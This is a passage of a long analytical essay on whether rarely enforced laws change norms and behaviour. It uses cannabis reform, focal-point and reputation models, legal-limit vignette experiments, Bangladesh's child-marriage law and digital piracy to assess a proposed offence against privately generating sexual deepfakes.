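Supporters of rarely enforced drug bans often argue that the bans limit use by sending the message that society disapproves, which would be an expressive effect. If this effect is strong, use should rise when a government stops sending that message, even if the drug gets no cheaper and no shops open to sell it.

Germany offers a fair test of legal status because the street price stayed at about ten euros a gram and commercial sale remained illegal. Cannabis became somewhat easier to get, mainly through home growing, which, if anything, should have increased use. Even so, researchers can't clearly distinguish the change in use from the earlier trend. In Britain, use fell while the government was describing cannabis as less serious, which is also evidence against a strong symbolic effect.

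Use rises more visibly when sellers enter the market. Bindler and Stoica cite American research in which regulated legal markets raised use among adults, and the Dutch rise came with the coffeeshops. ntv's *Wie gefährlich ist die Cannabis-Legalisierung?* (2026) reports an international comparison in which commercialisation was also the main factor in the health risks of legalisation. Shops bring advertising, convenience and price competition together, so these cases can't show which matters most.

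Norms also change without a change in the law. In German surveys, the share of adults who had used cannabis in the past year rose from 6.1% in 2015 to 7.1% in 2018, 8.8% in 2021 and 9.8% in 2024. Cannabis was still prohibited during all but the last of those surveys. Whatever message the ban sent, it did not stop use from growing, and the reform probably followed the shift in attitudes more than it caused it.

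There are good reasons not to dismiss symbolic force altogether. Most of these reforms kept possession illegal in some form, so some message of disapproval remained. MacCoun and colleagues note that illegality itself may influence people, whatever the size of the penalty. Germany did remove the illegality, but a norm formed over decades of prohibition may take more than a year or two to weaken. And a change that many people haven't heard of is a poor test of how its message would affect them. The evidence makes a large and immediate symbolic effect unlikely, but these studies could easily have missed a slow one.

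### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug laws seem to be most effective when they limit availability, but this is also the hardest effect to carry over to local generation. Cannabis users run out and have to find a seller, pay and carry the drug home again, and the authorities can make each step riskier or more expensive. Daniel needs to download a model only once, after which another thousand images cost him little more than electricity. Closing one website also achieves less than arresting one dealer because, unlike a dealer, a single remaining site can supply any number of new users.

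Drug use mainly affects the user, whereas a sexual deepfake has a victim who never agreed to it. Someone who thinks cannabis use is none of the state's business may still object to sexual deepfakes, so a deepfake law can probably draw on more existing disapproval than a cannabis law. That should help the law, but it also makes it harder to tell how much restraint comes from the law itself. Deepfake victims who find out also have a reason to go to the police, which people involved in a drug deal rarely have.

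Finally, nearly all of this evidence comes from governments relaxing an old ban, while creation offences are new. People who grew up under prohibition may keep avoiding cannabis out of habit after it becomes legal. A new ban on generating images of colleagues can't rely on a lifelong habit, but it does arrive while many people are still deciding what they think is acceptable.

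## How a law can work without punishment

A new offence can change what people do even if they don't fear the police. They may learn from the law that an act is harmful or widely disapproved of, and use it to predict how others will behave. They may also think worse of people who break the law, or obey it because they accept Parliament's authority or the rule itself. Most of the scholars who worked out these mechanisms were thinking of public acts, such as smoking in an airport, so it isn't obvious which mechanisms still work when Daniel is alone with his laptop.

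### Learning from the law

In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) describes law's expressive function as "making statements" rather than controlling behavior directly. He is mainly interested in statements that might change social norms. A statement can do that only if people learn something from it, and Richard McAdams (2000) mentions two things they could learn in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*.

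If politicians make sexual deepfakes a crime, Daniel may infer that more people disapprove of them than he had assumed, because politicians who want to keep their seats pay close attention to public opinion. He may also learn how risky or harmful making them is, since lawmakers may have heard from victims and experts whom he will never meet.

In a paper with Dhammika Dharmapala, McAdams connected the point about harm to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. If 101 legislators each have a 55% chance of judging correctly whether an act is harmful, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Real legislators follow their parties and read the same newspapers, so the gain is smaller.

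This mechanism works only on people who have heard of the law, think lawmakers knew something they didn't, and care about what they learn. Many people won't have heard of it, as the cannabis surveys showed. Others will learn little from a new offence. Daniel, for example, may already know that his colleague would be horrified. The law is more likely to sway someone who sincerely believes that a picture nobody else sees can't hurt anyone.

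### Coordinating with other people

McAdams's main theory concerns situations in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the other person to do. It doesn't require anyone to learn anything about right and wrong. His example is a smoker and a non-smoker sitting near each other in an airport. Each can yield or insist, and if both insist, there is an embarrassing scene. The table gives the non-smoker's payoff first.

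| | Smoker yields | Smoker insists |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Non-smoker insists | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

There are two stable outcomes in which each person makes a definite choice. Either the smoker insists and the non-smoker yields, or the reverse. In both, neither person can do better by changing course alone. The payoffs don't determine which outcome will occur, because that depends on expectations. If *p* is the chance that the smoker yields, the non-smoker can expect

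yielding: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

insisting: 2 × *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

The non-smoker does better by insisting when *p* is above two-thirds. If smokers have always had their way, *p* is close to zero and non-smokers keep quiet. A well-publicised smoking ban gives both people a reason to expect the non-smoker to object. A smoker who expects an objection would rather yield and get 0 than have a scene and get −2, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling without police enforcement.

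The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, more than half chose Grand Central Station. They chose it because they thought the other person probably would, though they had no duty to go there and no reason to think it better than other places. McAdams argues that a law can also create a focal point, even among people who see no moral obligation to obey it.

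The law has to be public enough that each person can assume the other knows about it. Both must also prefer to back down rather than have a confrontation. McAdams accepts that some people don't, and that only real sanctions will restrain them. An established convention can also defeat a new law. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced order to drive on the left would probably fail.

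A similar game begins when Daniel shows his picture to a friend. The friend can object or say nothing, and Daniel can back down or laugh it off. Before the offence existed, an uneasy friend might have said nothing, expecting Daniel to laugh. Now the friend has some reason to expect him to back down. A legal definition can also help by making a vague distinction clear, an effect McAdams calls labelling. If Daniel calls the picture a joke, the friend can reply that it is a sexual image made without consent, which is a crime.

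### Changing what an act reveals about a person

People judge one another by what they do, and a law can change those judgements. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model this with a choice between a considerate act (*a* = 1) and its opposite (*a* = 0). For Daniel, *a* = 1 means not making the image. His payoff is

*U* = (*v* × *e* − *c* + *y*) × *a* + *ε* × *ā* + *μ* × (E[*v* | *a*, *y*] − *v̄*)

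- *v* measures how much he cares about other people, and *e* how strongly that concern applies to this act. Together, *v* × *e* is what he would give up to avoid harming his colleague.
- *c* is the cost of refraining, which is the £50 that the image is worth to him.
- *y* is the legal incentive, here the 10 pence of expected penalty that he avoids.
- *ε* × *ā* is what he gains from other people's restraint. His own choice has no effect on it.
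- The last term is his reputation. It compares how considerate others think he is, given what he did, with the average person (*v̄*). The weight *μ* is larger if more people can see the act and if he cares more about their opinion.

He refrains if

*v* × *e* + *y* + *μ* × (E[*v* | *a* = 1] − E[*v* | *a* = 0]) ≥ *c*

The expression in brackets is the difference between how considerate people seem if they refrain and if they don't.

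Suppose many people are as tempted as Daniel, with values of *v* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let *e* be £100 and *μ* £60. All these figures are invented. Because *v* is spread evenly, people who refrain always average 0.5 higher on *v* than people who make the image, so making it in full view costs £30 in reputation. Everyone with *v* below (50 − 0.10 − 30)/100 = 0.199 makes the image, which is about 20% of the group.

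If nobody can see the act, *μ* is zero and the reputation term disappears. The cutoff becomes

*v\** = (*c* − *y*)/*e* = (50 − 0.10)/100 = 0.499

About half of them now make the image, though they are no less considerate than before. Thirty people in a hundred had refrained only because of what others would think.

In a more realistic population, where most people are near the average and few are at the extremes, the reputational cost also depends on how common the act is. Making such an image marks someone as unusually inconsiderate if almost everyone else refrains, but reveals little about them if half of people do it. A small legal push against a rare and visible act can therefore have a large effect, because those who continue look worse as more people stop. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that symbolic fines can sometimes cause large changes in behavior this way.

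People may also draw conclusions from the size of the penalty. If they see a harsh penalty as evidence of serious harm, they should be more likely to hold back. But they may instead see it as evidence that offending is common, which weakens the stigma. A mild penalty can then work better, because it suggests that the public already behaves well. If ministers announce a tough new offence by describing an epidemic of deepfakes, Daniel may conclude that many men he knows are making them.

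### Accepting the authority or the rule

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people comply largely because they see the law as legitimate, meaning they think the authorities have a right to be obeyed. In Tyler's account, this belief depends heavily on whether people think the authorities act fairly. People who hold this belief can obey a new rule from the day it takes effect, even if they disagree with it.

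People who internalise a law are committed to that particular rule rather than to whoever made it, so they may keep following it after a repeal. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, the economist Robert Cooter distinguishes between treating a legal penalty as a price and treating the obligation as a value. Daniel would compare 10 pence with £50 and make the image if he saw the penalty as a price, but he wouldn't make that comparison if he saw the obligation as a value. Cooter writes that an obligation becomes a social norm when many people in a community internalise it.

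Even if Daniel weighs guilt just as he would weigh a fine, guilt has an advantage, because he always knows what he has done. Guilt that he would pay £60 to avoid is enough to stop him. If he had a one in 10,000 chance of being punished, the fine would have to be £600,000 to deter him as much.

*A Theory of Unenforced Laws* (Miceli and Mungan, 2021) assumes that some fraction of people comply reflexively as soon as the government announces a law. Depending on that fraction and on how harmful the act is, the best policy in the model may be to leave the act legal, ban it and enforce the ban, or ban it without enforcement. The model doesn't explain why people comply reflexively, or how many would do so for a given law.

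Legitimacy also has limits, because a person may accept Parliament's right to regulate what people publish but not what they do alone at home. Internalisation usually takes time, and people have few chances to absorb a rule they rarely hear about. Nadler (2017) argues in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* that people's response to a law usually depends on the groups they belong to. An office worker whose colleagues are appalled by deepfakes may internalise the new rule quickly, while a member of a forum that trades them may come to see it as an attack on the group.

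### When nobody can see the act

The standard example of an unenforced rule that works is the sign telling owners to clean up after their dogs. Daniel has no passers-by around him, though, as dog owners usually do.

Bénabou and Tirole consider acts that neighbours see but the government can't regulate, such as helping others, and acts that the government sees but neighbours don't, such as evading tax. Local generation is hidden from both. With *μ* at zero and *y* at a few pence, Daniel's choice in the model depends almost entirely on how much he wants the image and how much he cares about his colleague.

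A friend or partner may still find an image that is hidden from the police. In the invented figures used earlier, a partner finds it in 5% of cases, but only one in a hundred of those discoveries leads to punishment. A partner can also leave without proof beyond reasonable doubt. But with a 5% chance of discovery, the £30 reputational cost becomes an expected cost of £1.50 at most. That is three times what the same chance of discovery adds to Daniel's expected fine, but far too little to outweigh the £50.

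He can also show the picture only to people who admire it, which improves his reputation among them. And he gets no credit for refraining, because nobody can see that either.

The coordination mechanism doesn't work at all while he is alone, because no one else's actions or expectations affect his payoff. Learning that other people disapprove also has little effect if they will never know what he did, unless he takes their disapproval as evidence that the act is wrong.

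A law may still convince Daniel that the harm is greater than he thought. He may obey out of respect for the law or because he has internalised the rule. He may also care what his conduct shows him about himself. Bénabou and Tirole point out that their reputation term can represent self-image, because people judge their own character by what they do. Once the law makes the act a sexual offence, Daniel would have to think of himself as someone who commits sexual offences rather than someone who plays crude jokes.

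The table compares these influences in the same invented population. Each of the last four rows changes one thing from the case where nobody can see the act.

| Situation | Share who make the image |
|---|---|
| Everyone can see the act | 19.9% |
| Nobody can see the act | 49.9% |
| The expected penalty doubles to 20 pence | 49.8% |
| People take the harm more seriously (*e* rises to £125) | 39.9% |
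| People judge themselves half as harshly as others would | 34.9% |
| The image is worth only £30, because no friend wants to see it | 29.9% |

Doubling a tiny penalty makes almost no difference. The other changes matter much more, but the model can't show that a law would cause them. And a greater sense of harm changes conduct in the model only if people care at least partly about the effects of their actions, not just about feeling virtuous.

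The last row shows how other people could influence an act they never see. If Daniel wants the image partly to show it to friends, he has less reason to make it once he expects them to be disgusted. Someone who wants it only for private use would be unaffected.

A law might also change how victims, schools and companies behave. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats laws as a kind of explicit norm, and points out that the disapproval behind a law can come from ordinary people as well as from a central authority. A victim may be more willing to complain if she expects others to take her seriously. A school that used to dismiss such pictures as a prank may start to discipline pupils, and a company may delete a model it had tolerated. None of them needs to catch Daniel making the image. But most of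 them respond to sharing or to the supply of tools, so they influence private image-making only indirectly.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could accept all of these mechanisms in principle and still argue that they do nothing to justify a creation offence:

1. A law's message has no moral value of its own, so the offence is worthwhile only if it changes what people do.
2. A person generating images alone has no audience, so other people's opinions and reactions can't restrain him.
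3. A law that costs little to pass and nothing to enforce is cheap talk, so it gives him no reason to change his beliefs.
4. If some people do hold back, they probably just overestimate the risk of punishment, and they will learn better.

In *Expressive theories of law*, Matthew Adler defends something close to the opening premise. Adler argues against the view that the meaning of an official act helps determine whether the act is morally right. A utilitarian can still accept the separate claim that a law's message has useful effects. On the utilitarian view, officials should say whatever leads to the best results, just as they should build whatever bridges do.

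Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, reply that Adler confuses expressing an attitude with communicating it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express an intention to steal, though she doesn't mean to communicate it. They argue that a state can also express contempt or respect through its laws, whatever individual lawmakers feel, and that it ought to express the right attitudes towards its citizens. A supporter of the creation offence could argue on this basis that leaving sexual deepfakes legal expresses indifference to the women in them, even if a ban would not prevent any images. Adler answered that he had criticised only theories about linguistic meaning and had taken no position on others.

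So the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and neither makes a claim about how many people a law restrains. Their dispute matters most if a law turns out to restrain no one. Sunstein is sympathetic to expressive laws but puts results first, arguing that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement with bad consequences, however noble it seems.

The premise that Daniel has no audience is largely right when he makes the image, but it leaves out his conscience, his plans for the image, and everyone who might react later.

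In game theory, cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect the players' payoffs, doesn't bind them and can't be checked. Even if an unenforceable law is cheap talk, it may still help people coordinate, because those who want to avoid a clash can use any signal they both notice. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports an experiment with a game like the smoking one. A message highlighting one outcome made that outcome more likely, even when the players knew that a random device had picked the message. This helps explain how a law might embolden Daniel's friend, but not how it might change what Daniel does on his own.

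The objection is stronger against the idea that people learn from the law. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can treat a tough penalty as evidence of serious harm because penalties are costly, and a government that knew the harm was small would not want to impose them. An unenforced offence avoids most of that cost. Passing one still takes up parliamentary time, and politicians who misread the public may lose votes, so it should be moderately good evidence of disapproval. It is poor evidence that anyone is watching, because the model implies that a government can't use penalties to convince people that their neighbours are vigilant. Every government would like them to believe that, whether or not it was true.

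The premise about mistaken fear is the hardest to answer. Someone who refrains out of respect for the law behaves the same as someone who wrongly thinks the police can see his screen. McAdams's theory makes the two even harder to separate, because a penalty that exists only on paper may help a law stand out from other messages. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* concedes that the focal point theory is extremely difficult to test in the field. Mitu Gulati, reviewing McAdams's later book on expressive law, observes that similar traffic signs work much better in some countries than in others. Differences in expectations could explain that, but differences in penalties or legitimacy could explain it equally well.

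Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, complains that game-theoretic models of norms seemed able to explain too much. If smokers obey an unenforced ban, a theorist can say the law created a focal point, and if they ignore it, that the old convention was stronger. McAdams admits that theory alone can't predict whether people will follow the law or the old convention.

However, the rival explanations make different predictions about individuals. If people obey the law because they overestimate the risk of being caught, those with the highest estimates should be the most restrained. Their restraint should fade as they hear of others who were never caught, and largely disappear if they are convinced of the true odds. People who have internalised the rule should still obey it in both cases. Researchers can therefore ask people separately about the risk and their moral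 views, or tell some of them the real chance of punishment and see whether they still obey.

They can also study people who aren't at risk of punishment, such as Daniel's friend, who commits no offence by staying silent. If friends become more likely to object after the law passes, an exaggerated fear of the police is unlikely to be the reason.

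## Experiments on whether laws change norms

Lawmakers tend to ban what many voters already dislike, so strong disapproval of an illegal act doesn't show that the law caused the disapproval. To find out whether it did, researchers need to compare people who are alike except that they face, or know of, different laws.

### When the law changes

Some Swiss cantons used to fine citizens who failed to vote, usually less than a dollar. Patricia Funk studied four cantons that abolished the duty to vote and found that turnout fell. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) point out in *Law and Norms* that people were unlikely to have voted for fear of such a small fine. But Funk didn't measure norms, so it is unclear whether people had voted out of respect for the obligation or because their neighbours might notice if they didn't.

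Researchers have also tested rules in laboratory games, such as a minimum contribution to a common fund. Some of these rules changed what players did even though the penalties were too small to make obeying more profitable than disobeying, and the effect could continue after the rule was removed. Players usually don't learn who gave what, so a weak rule may work even when other players can't see who obeys it, although players do know that the experimenter is recording their choices.

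Tankard and Paluck (2017) directly measured norms around the time of the US Supreme Court's ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. Fear of punishment can't explain this, because the ruling didn't threaten anyone with punishment. Other events at the time are harder to rule out. Lane and colleagues warn that legal changes often coincide with events, such as heavier media debate, that could shift norms by themselves.

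A deepfake law with the same effect might make Daniel's friend more willing to object, but it would do less to restrain Daniel when he is alone.

### Either side of a legal limit

A legal limit allows a cleaner comparison. In one scenario from *Law and Norms*, a British shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known as a local vandal. Each participant read one version, in which the youth was within four months of his eighteenth birthday, for example 17 years and 11 months old or 18 years and one month. A month makes almost no difference to how much harm alcohol does, so without a law, opinions of the sale should change only gradually with the youth's age. If they are much worse just below 18 than just above it, the law is the likely cause.

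To measure the norm rather than personal opinions, the researchers asked participants to rate the sale on a four-step scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". Some of them could win £30 if their rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for reporting what they thought most others would say.

Participants could also have matched one another by calling every legal act appropriate and every illegal act inappropriate, whatever the real norm was. To check for this, the researchers asked another group for their own opinions, with no prize for matching, and then paid a further group to guess the most common answer. The two methods gave similar results.

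The published version of the study, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), covers about 7,000 people in the UK, the US and China. The 2021 version used five scenarios and covered about 5,800 people in the UK and China. The table shows how far the average rating fell in the British samples when the act crossed the limit. Ratings run from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.67.

| Scenario | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
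|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €100 below the limit | €100 above it | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Sex with a young person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

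In the top three scenarios, a similar change in age or cash that didn't cross the limit made little difference. People's own opinions also fell sharply at the limits, unlike attitudes after the same-sex marriage ruling. British participants had lived with most of these limits for years, whereas the ruling was new. Attitudes may therefore take longer to change than perceptions of other people's views.

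The driving laws had the least effect among British students. The fall at the speed limit was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the general trend, and the fall at the alcohol limit was borderline. Participants thought that drivers could easily break these laws by accident and that the police would struggle to measure the offence accurately. The law generally had less influence on those who held these beliefs. Among 248 Chinese students, the drink-driving limit again had no significant effect, but the speed limit had one of the largest effects.

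Two further British experiments tested whether the law itself was responsible. One added a fake limit to each story, such as a petition arguing that driving is appropriate only up to 75 mph. If people react to any limit, legal or not, ratings should also have fallen at the fake limits. In seven of ten tests they didn't change significantly, and in one of the other three they rose. The fake limit mattered as much as the real one only for drink-driving.

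In the other experiment, participants judged people's character. They thought someone just over a legal limit was less likely than someone just under it to keep a promise to a friend or return excess change. Breaking the law by a trivial margin therefore damages a person's reputation, much as Bénabou and Tirole's model of reputation would suggest.

Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, used the same method with about 4,000 Americans to test whether the effect depends on who breaks the law. They varied the gender of a character in each story in Texas, and the character's race in Florida. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a difference. A father who gave a gun to a son just under the legal age lost more approval if he was African American than if he was white, and this result was borderline after correcting for multiple tests. The study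 could have missed moderate differences, but illegal acts seem to carry stigma largely regardless of who commits them.

Driving laws again had a weak effect in the American results. In Texas, ratings of a female casino employee fell by about 1.0 if she admitted someone under age, but ratings of a female driver fell by less than 0.2 if she exceeded the speed or alcohol limit. In Florida, neither driving law had a significant effect on judgements of African American drivers, and the results for white drivers weren't significantly different.

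The experiments compare two nearly identical acts under a limit already in force, not a country before and after a ban, so they can't show how quickly a new law would change opinion. The method also needs a numerical limit, which a ban on sexual deepfakes doesn't have. Most importantly, the experiments measured how participants judged a character in a story, not whether they obeyed these laws themselves.

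### Bangladesh: a tougher law that few expected to matter

*Can the law affect attitudes and behavior* (Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj, 2025), a study of child marriage in rural Bangladesh, is the closest test of whether a poorly enforced law changes actual behavior. A survey had found that 59% of Bangladeshi women aged 20 to 24 had married before 18, although 18 had long been the legal minimum for women. Under a 1929 law, the penalty for taking part in or arranging such a marriage was up to a month in prison or a fine of 1,000 taka, about $12.50.

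In 2017 parliament raised the maximum punishment to two years in prison, a fine of 100,000 taka, or both. It also added an exception for marriages that a court considers in the minor's best interests, with no lower age limit. The authorities had rarely enforced the old law. The new law did not yet have implementing rules when the researchers arrived in the villages in mid-2018, and at most 18% of the people they interviewed could have known about it.

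The researchers showed a short drama about the marriage of a 15-year-old girl to 971 women and 786 of their relatives. They randomly assigned each household to one of three versions, which were nearly identical shot by shot:

- The control version mentioned the old penalties.
- The "harsher penalties" version mentioned the new ones.
- The "penalties and exception" version mentioned the new penalties and the court exception.

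They also randomly varied how many relatives saw the video besides the woman. The interviewers didn't know which version they were showing. Afterwards they asked about attitudes. Five and ten months later, the team telephoned the women who had unmarried daughters to ask whether any of the daughters had married.

The control group also heard that child marriage was illegal, and most people already knew the minimum age. The experiment therefore tests the effect of learning that a ban has become much tougher, not of having a ban compared with no ban.

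#### What happened to attitudes

If the tougher law signalled society's values, people who heard of it should have concluded that others favoured later marriage. Estimates of others' views had room to rise, because people in the control group thought on average that a girl should marry at 18.7 but that others in their village would say 17.3.

In the full sample, hearing about either version of the new law didn't significantly change what people thought their village considered the right age to marry. The interviewers also described a girl who wanted to turn down a marriage offer, and asked whether neighbours and relatives would approve if her parents supported her. Among families with an unmarried teenage daughter, hearing about the harsher penalties reduced the share who expected approval by about 15 percentage points. These families seem to have expected more pressure to marry their daughters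 early.

Women's own views on the right age did not change. Men who heard about the new law, with or without the exception, gave an age 8 to 10 months lower than men in the control group, though the evidence for this is weak.

Hostility to the law alone doesn't explain some of the other results. The interviewers gave each participant 200 taka and invited them to donate some of it to a charity that works against child marriage. People who had heard about the harsher penalties gave about 6 taka more than the control group. Amirapu and colleagues suggest that the charity also appealed to traditional families because it mediates and offers a way to settle matters without the police. Among families with teenage daughters, those who also heard about the exception thought their village's preferred age of marriage was about half a year higher than the control group did. None of the researchers' theories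 predicts this difference.

#### What happened to marriages

The follow-up calls covered 261 girls who were unmarried and aged 13 to 17 at the time of the video. At ten months, they covered 234 of these girls or their peers. The table shows the share of girls in the control group who had married and, for the other groups, the estimated change in percentage points.

| Group | After 5 months | After 10 months |
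|---|---|---|
| Control group, share married | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Harsher penalties | +7.2 | +7.3 |
| Penalties and exception | +2.4 (not significant) | +3.9 (not significant) |
| Harsher penalties, father or family elder also saw the video | +11.0 | +15.0 |
| Harsher penalties, only the mother saw it | +3.1 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) |

Hearing about tougher penalties for child marriage led to more child marriage. The rise appeared mainly where the father or an elder had seen the video as well as the mother, which makes sense in a country where relatives arrange most marriages. This pattern also suggests that mothers who saw it alone kept the information to themselves.

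However, these figures come from a small number of girls. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 87 girls at five months, so the control group's 1.2% would be one married girl and the 7.2-point increase about six more. The difference between the two versions of the new law was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the exception softened the reaction.

False answers are a less serious worry. Mothers reported that 69% of their married daughters had married before 18, which suggests that few were afraid to admit an early marriage.

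#### Why more girls married

Some parents may have hurried to marry off their daughters before the authorities began to enforce the new law. Suppose a family plans to marry off a 15-year-old at 16 and won't consider waiting until 18. If the family expects the law to be enforced next year but not this year, it can reduce its risk by holding the wedding now. In the researchers' model, other families with the same expectation decide to wait until the legal age, so the total effect depends on how many families respond in each way.

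Something similar happened in British India. The 1929 law, which originally set the minimum marriage age for girls at 14, took effect six months after it was announced. Roy and Tam estimate that the share of girls married at ages five to ten rose by 20% to 29%, compared with princely states outside British rule.

The timing in Bangladesh fits this explanation only loosely. Among families who heard only about the harsher penalties, the estimated rise in marriages was larger before the implementing rules came out in November 2018 than afterwards, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Families who also heard about the exception married off their daughters faster mainly after the rules came out, perhaps because they saw a legal way to do so.

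The other explanation is that family elders pushed back. Amirapu and colleagues model an elder who declares a customary age of marriage and gains prestige from families who stay close to it. Suppose families add to his prestige only if they marry their daughters within two years of that age. If the customary age is 17, a family that obeys the law and waits until 18 still adds to his prestige. As more families obey, he gains by raising the customary age towards 18.

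To use invented ages, if the custom is 15, a family that waits until 18 is beyond his influence. A tougher law then takes away the families most open to later marriage. Those who remain prefer younger brides, so he has less reason to compromise and may lower the customary age. The model therefore predicts that a law backfires when it is too far from local custom.

Several results support this. The rise in marriages was concentrated in households where an elder or father had seen the video and where the mother had married before 18. Men's answers also moved in the traditional direction, but they moved about as much when the men heard about the exception, which should have reduced the backlash. Elders and hurried parents may both have contributed to the rise, and the evidence doesn't show how much came from each.

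The videos did not change beliefs about how common child marriage was, so the tougher penalties don't seem to have backfired by making the offence look widespread.

Hurried parents would be an example of deterrence backfiring, because they were reacting to a punishment they expected, and resistant elders would be an example of a law's message backfiring. Neither reaction is evidence that people ignored the law.

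Amirapu and colleagues also describe laws that affected how people carried out a practice more than whether they did. When Mexico raised its minimum marriage age to 18, child marriages went underground and the share of births to women under 18 didn't fall. In Senegal, legal sanctions against female genital cutting lowered the age at which girls were cut. Camilotti, who studied the Senegalese case, attributes this to families abandoning the communal ritual so that the authorities would be less likely to find out.

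### How far this carries over to private conduct

Of the possible effects of laws, changes in norms are the best tested. Existing legal limits strongly influence how people judge an act, except in some areas such as driving. A new legal decision can also change what people believe others think, as one on same-sex marriage did. But a tougher marriage law in Bangladesh failed to build support for later marriage, and it led some families to expect later marriage to be less common.

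There is less evidence on whether laws change behavior, and it is mixed. Swiss turnout fell after the repeal of a legal duty to vote that carried almost no penalty, while child marriages in Bangladesh rose after people heard about a penalty that the authorities rarely imposed. The voting law was in line with custom, but the marriage law conflicted with it. If most people already find sexual deepfakes repugnant, a law against them is closer to the Swiss case, although a forum whose members trade them could react more like the Bangladeshi elders.

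The American vignettes included managers who paid a few cents less than the minimum wage or offered too little parental leave, and ratings of these managers fell sharply at the legal limit. A firm that cares about its reputation might respond to that kind of disapproval, but none of these studies measured what companies do.

These results are harder to apply to someone generating images alone. Voters and wedding parties can be seen, and neighbours can report a child marriage before it takes place. In the vignettes, participants knew exactly what the character had done. Their answers show how Daniel's friend might judge him after seeing the image, but they don't show what Daniel would do if he expected nobody to see it.

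The model behind the vignette studies implies that the stigma itself should weaken if punishment is very unlikely. People who break the law despite a large expected penalty must care unusually little about others, so observers think much worse of them. If the expected penalty is close to zero, crossing the legal line reveals almost nothing extra about them. In the simplest version that Goerges and colleagues describe, where people's concern for others is evenly spread and courts never convict by mistake, the loss of reputation from crossing the line is proportional to the expected penalty. With a £1,000 fine, cutting the chance of conviction from 5% to 0.01% would lower the expected penalty from £50 to 10p and make this part of the stigma 500 times smaller.

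The model's prediction is probably too strong. The effect of law on norms also appeared in China, where the rule of law is weaker than in Britain, though the chance of conviction there isn't necessarily close to zero. Participants strongly condemned a traveller who secretly carried slightly too much cash through customs. In Florida, ratings fell by about half a point when a medical marijuana patient bought enough to exceed the legal limit on possession. Both acts are fairly easy to hide, yet people thought worse of them once they were illegal.

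People's own opinions changed at the legal limits, along with their beliefs about other people. This is the most useful finding for private conduct, because someone who has come to think that an illegal act is wrong still thinks so when nobody is watching. But the participants were judging a shopkeeper or a traveller and had nothing to gain from the offence themselves. Daniel would be judging something he wants to do, so he may find it easier to make an exception.

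## Digital piracy: laws against a common practice

In early 2009, about four in five young Swedes were illegally downloading music, films or other copyrighted files at least occasionally, according to a survey in Svensson and Larsson's *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe* (2012). Digital piracy shows what happens when a law prohibits something that most people in a group already do and few think is wrong. Like local generation, it takes place at home on a private computer. It is easier to detect, though, because people who swap files over a peer-to-peer network connect directly to strangers' computers, which reveals their IP addresses.

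### When the witnesses are offenders too

The authorities learn of many offences from witnesses. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite figures on workplace fraud in which tips exposed 42% of cases and law enforcement agencies detected only 2% themselves. They model what happens to such tips when a law conflicts with common practice.

In the model, each person decides how far to go in some behavior, such as evading tax, and the law sets a cap on it. Each person is then paired with a random partner and can see what that partner has done. A law-abiding person reports a partner who is over the cap, and the partner pays a fine and has to come down to the cap. Reporting limits the harm from the partner's conduct and brings it closer to the law-abiding person's own, which makes it easier for the two to deal with each other. For example, two firms find it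 awkward to trade if one hides half its sales and the other hides none. But someone who is also over the cap keeps quiet, because an investigation could expose them both. Each new offender therefore leaves one fewer person willing to report, which makes offending safer for everyone else.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a strict law can end up with less compliance than a mild one. Suppose that 100 people would like to copy different numbers of songs each month, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each song is worth £1 to them and the fine is £40. If *s* is the share of people who obey, a person who wants *θ* songs breaks a cap of *L* songs when

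(1 − *s*) × (*θ* − *L*) > *s* × 40

The left-hand side is the value of the extra songs, which the person keeps only if the partner is an offender too. The right-hand side is the expected fine.

If the law sets a mild cap of 50 songs and everyone who wants more ignores it at first, half the people still obey. The expected fine is then £20, so breaking the law is worthwhile only for the ten people who want more than 90 songs. The other 90 are now willing to report them, which raises the expected fine to £36. Even the person who wants the most songs can expect to gain only £5, so the last ten obey too.

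Under a strict cap of 10 songs, if everyone who wants more than 10 ignores the cap, only ten people are left to report anyone, and the expected fine is £4. People who want up to about 14 songs then decide to obey, which slightly raises the risk for the rest, and a few more follow. The process stops when 20 people obey, because the expected fine is then £8, the same as the gain from breaking the cap for someone who wants 20 songs. The other 80 keep exceeding the cap. The average person copies 41.5 songs a month under the strict cap, compared with 37.5 under the mild one.

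Full compliance is possible under the strict cap too, since a lone offender among 99 law-abiding people would be sure to meet one of them. The outcome depends on what people expect, and people who have always copied freely will expect others to stay silent. Raising the fine slightly, from £40 to £47, would also eventually make everyone in this example comply. In the full model, a smaller increase means that fewer people break the law, but those who still do are the keenest, and they go further because they expect to deal with one another.

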